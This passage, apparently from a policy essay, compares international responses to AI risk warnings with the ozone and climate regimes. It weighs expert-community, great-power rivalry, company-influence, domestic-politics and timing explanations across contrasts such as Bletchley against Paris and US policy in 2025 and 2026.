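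Researchers have proposed six largely independent methods of checking whether states comply with an AI agreement. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Such a state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

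*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres could often make up for the missing technology. Washington and Beijing would have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities, so part of the obstacle is political. Verification can only show that a country is obeying a rule. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a particular rule, such as a cap on training, would make anyone safer. Chemists had largely answered that question for CFCs before the negotiations began.

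### Rival explanations

These differences show why AI is a harder problem than ozone, but they don't settle why governments responded as they did. Perhaps the experts never became an epistemic community in Haas's sense. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) noted doubts about whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to play the part that arms controllers had played in the 1972 missile treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* observes that "safety" in Joe Biden's 2023 order seemed to cover concerns ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biological security. People with different aims could support the order without agreeing on what the danger was.

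Kalish argues nearly the opposite, that even a robust expert community fails when its agenda conflicts with how states think about power. According to the thesis, early interest in safety rules in Washington gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a strategic wish to deploy AI. In Beijing, experts gained a place in institutions and the state supported ethical principles for AI, but it put ideological conformity and national security first.

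The original theory leaves room for this. Haas assumes that governments want to reduce uncertainty as well as gain power and wealth, but he does not say which aim will prevail. However, some of Kalish's evidence points to other causes. Political fragmentation and deregulation are domestic matters, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably care about ideological conformity even without an American rival.

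Experts may also have helped create the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the people behind Biden's export controls on advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared, many in Washington came to believe that AI able to match people at most tasks might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. If that account is right, experts did change what the American government wanted: they convinced officials that AI would be enormously powerful, and the officials concluded that the United States had to build it first.

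Company influence is another candidate. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry affects American policy:

- Fifteen described agenda-setting, such as promoting arguments against regulation or steering discussion towards some problems and away from others.
- Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy.
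- Ten mentioned influence over academic research.
- Nine said that companies use their control of information to shape policy.

The interviewees worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. They call industry influence "regulatory capture" only if it produces a result against the public interest. Their study is good evidence of how companies seek influence, but it can't show how different any policy would have been without that influence. The interviewees were also a small group with nobody from industry, and may have overestimated the companies' power.

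Companies have also used the rivalry with China to promote their own interests. Transformer describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Donald Trump's AI plan. Transformer is not a neutral observer, because its main funder also pays for AI safety work, but these examples are easy to check.

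Domestic politics might matter more than any of this. A new president or agency head can change a policy whatever the experts say, as happened with ozone. The United States returned to the issue in 1983 even though scientific forecasts of ozone loss had become less alarming. Sunstein links this partly to William Ruckelshaus replacing Ann Gorsuch as head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

Or it may be too early to judge the AI warnings. Someone judging the ozone scientists in 1982, when the United States had lost interest, might well have concluded that they had failed. The ozone warnings took thirteen years to work, and thirteen years from the extinction-risk statement would be 2036. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* stresses that AI is developing much faster than earlier global problems did, so action after thirteen years may come too late. This explanation is also impossible to refute unless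 it predicts something sooner, such as reluctant governments becoming less resistant as evidence builds up.

The explanations make different predictions about four contrasts in the record.

| Explanation | EU against the United States and China | Washington before and after January 2025 | Bletchley against Paris | 2025 against 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full expert community | Weak action everywhere | Little change | Little change, or more action as assessments improve | More action only if experts agree more |
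| Great-power competition | More restraint outside the two rivals | Little change unless the rivalry sharpens | Less agreement only if the rivalry sharpens | No limits on capability, even after shocks |
| Company influence | Weaker rules where the leading companies are | Change if different companies gain access | Change if hosts or participants favour industry more | Policy follows companies' demands |
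| Domestic politics | Differences follow national institutions and voters | Sharp change with the president | Change with the governments taking part | Change if voters or coalitions shift |
| Too early | Different speeds, same direction | Any reversal is temporary | Any setback is temporary | More action as evidence grows |

### Europe against the United States and China

The EU has binding duties for developers of frontier AI, while the American federal government has none and China's binding rules mainly control content. Disagreements among experts can't explain this difference, because the same published warnings were available to all three. Great-power competition can explain it, because the EU is not one of the two main rivals. Company influence can also explain it, because most of the companies that bear the cost of Europe's rules are American. The comparison can't distinguish between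 these two explanations, because the main rivals, the US and China, also have most of the leading companies.

Expected gains and losses seem to explain European policy better than a tradition of caution does. In the 1980s European governments resisted controls on CFCs while the United States demanded them, and on climate change the positions were reversed. Sunstein attributes the reversal largely to what each side expected to gain and lose. France, Germany and Italy acted similarly in 2023, when they opposed binding duties that might have hurt the French developer Mistral.

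The company explanation is harder to apply to China, because Chinese developers can't campaign against their government as openly as American ones can. Baker and colleagues report that Beijing also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security, which supports Kalish. But Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI does not mention human-level AI and concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy. The government might therefore have avoided limits for the sake of growth, even without an American rival. Singer and colleagues expected both domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to affect what China's safety experts could achieve, and the evidence so far does not show which mattered more.

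California passed a law even though its legislators had heard the warnings about China and many of the companies are based in the state. The law was weaker than the experts wanted. The warnings about China may have persuaded legislators less than the companies' objections did, because a state does not conduct foreign policy.

### Washington before and after January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests on his first day back in office. Rivalry with China can't explain this by itself, because Biden believed in it too and still made reporting compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called it a rare belief that the two men shared, and attributed the federal government's lack of interest in regulating AI to it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump was right. But R1 was released on the day Trump revoked the order,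 so it probably didn't prompt the decision.

Officials also used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies on chips. Biden restricted exports to slow China down. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. If a belief can support either policy, something else must explain which one a government chooses.

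The change of president is the obvious explanation, and this contrast most clearly favours domestic politics. But it can't rule out company influence, because a different set of companies and investors gained access at the same time. Transformer describes Biden's export policy as close to Anthropic's views and Trump's as closer to those of the chipmaker Nvidia. One of Trump's AI advisers had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so it is hard to separate politics from industry influence.

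The weakness of the expert community explains the least about why the AI warnings have not worked as the ozone warnings did. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that American and Chinese researchers cooperated more closely on AI governance during Trump's second term, even as cooperation on policy broke down. If governments had mainly been waiting for experts to work together, cooperation on policy should have increased too.

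### From Bletchley to Paris

A better expert assessment did not immediately bring more agreement among governments. Experts had more to offer at the Paris summit than at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, because the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out. Yet the United States and Britain, which had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Paris declaration. Vice President JD Vance promised at the summit that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide".

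Rivalry does not explain the change well either, since the United States and China were already competing when both signed at Bletchley. The American refusal is consistent with the change of president, but Britain had also changed its government, and France, the new host, had an AI developer of its own to promote. These changes coincided, so comparing the summits can't show how much each one mattered. A refusal to sign also doesn't prove that a government rejected the warnings, because the agenda had changed since Bletchley.

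### What changed in 2026

The contrast within 2026 is the most informative, because the American president, the leading companies and the rivalry with China all stayed the same. Executives and lawmakers met at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington on 24 March, two weeks before officials summoned the heads of American banks over Anthropic's Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the forum agreed the AI race had become an existential battle, and that anxiety about China came up in nearly every session. By the end of the year the same administration had ordered classified testing of frontier models and agreed to exchange incident reports with China.

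New capabilities and real incidents are the most likely cause, which suggests that earlier judgements of failure were premature. Rivalry evidently does not prevent governments from cooperating on measures that require them to give up little. But they stopped well short of limiting what companies may build, as Kalish's argument would lead us to expect. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* calls the American testing process voluntary, contested and incomplete, and finds that no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models.

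The July break-in was much better evidence about loss of control than Mythos, but it changed American policy less, which is a problem for the view that evidence will move governments in time. Companies may also have influenced policy, since Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were asking for common standards and incident reporting in the same months. Overall, rivalry best explains what Washington has refused to do under both presidents, while domestic politics, companies and shocks better explain how far it went within those limits.

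### Was ozone too easy a standard?

Ozone is an unusually favourable case to compare AI with. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem and climate change a "wicked" one. A tame problem has a recognisable solution, as an equation does. With a wicked problem, people disagree about what would count as success, and governments can only manage it. Grundmann wants people to stop talking loosely about "learning from Montreal". Carbon Brief quotes a similar view, that governments could act on ozone "with limited costs and limited complications".

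The objection is largely right, but it relies on hindsight. Producers fought regulation for more than ten years, and governments had to create some of the favourable conditions. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the work in 1986, as regulation became likely, and spent more than $45 million in 1989 alone. The prospect of regulation therefore helped to produce the substitutes that made it affordable. Strict rules on AI might also spur safety research, although DuPont's chemists had a much clearer idea of what they were looking for than AI safety researchers do.

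Climate change is the better test of whether AI experts failed because they disagreed. Climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and an international panel created in 1988 soon gave governments an assessment of the evidence. Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause, but they agree about the cause of warming far more than AI experts agree about the risks of AI.

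The framework convention on climate change that governments signed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits, but the United States stayed out and many members failed to meet their obligations. The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on voluntary national policies. Sunstein blames the American refusal of Kyoto on its perceived costs, since prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose even if every member complied. The Senate had opposed such a treaty by 95 votes to none. Daniel Magraw, in a reply published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change and trusts cost-benefit analysis too much. But even if the studies were wrong, American politicians believed that the treaty would cost the country more than it gained.

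A much stronger expert community than AI's therefore failed to secure deep cuts when restraint looked expensive. Closer agreement among AI experts would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough. If experts bring about binding cooperation only where restraint is already cheap, Haas's theory adds less to an ordinary explanation based on national interest than its supporters hope.

AI is easier to regulate than greenhouse gases in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while farms, homes, vehicles and power stations in every country emit greenhouse gases. But competition makes AI harder to regulate, since governments may hope to dominate their rivals through AI and have no such reason to emit more carbon dioxide.

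Grundmann suggests breaking the climate problem into smaller ones, such as cement or steel, each with its own measure of success. Governments have begun to do the same with AI, dealing separately with hacking and incident reports. These smaller problems are easier to agree on, and a government can tell whether it has done what it promised. But none of the measures Washington and Beijing have adopted so far would stop a company from training a system it could not control.
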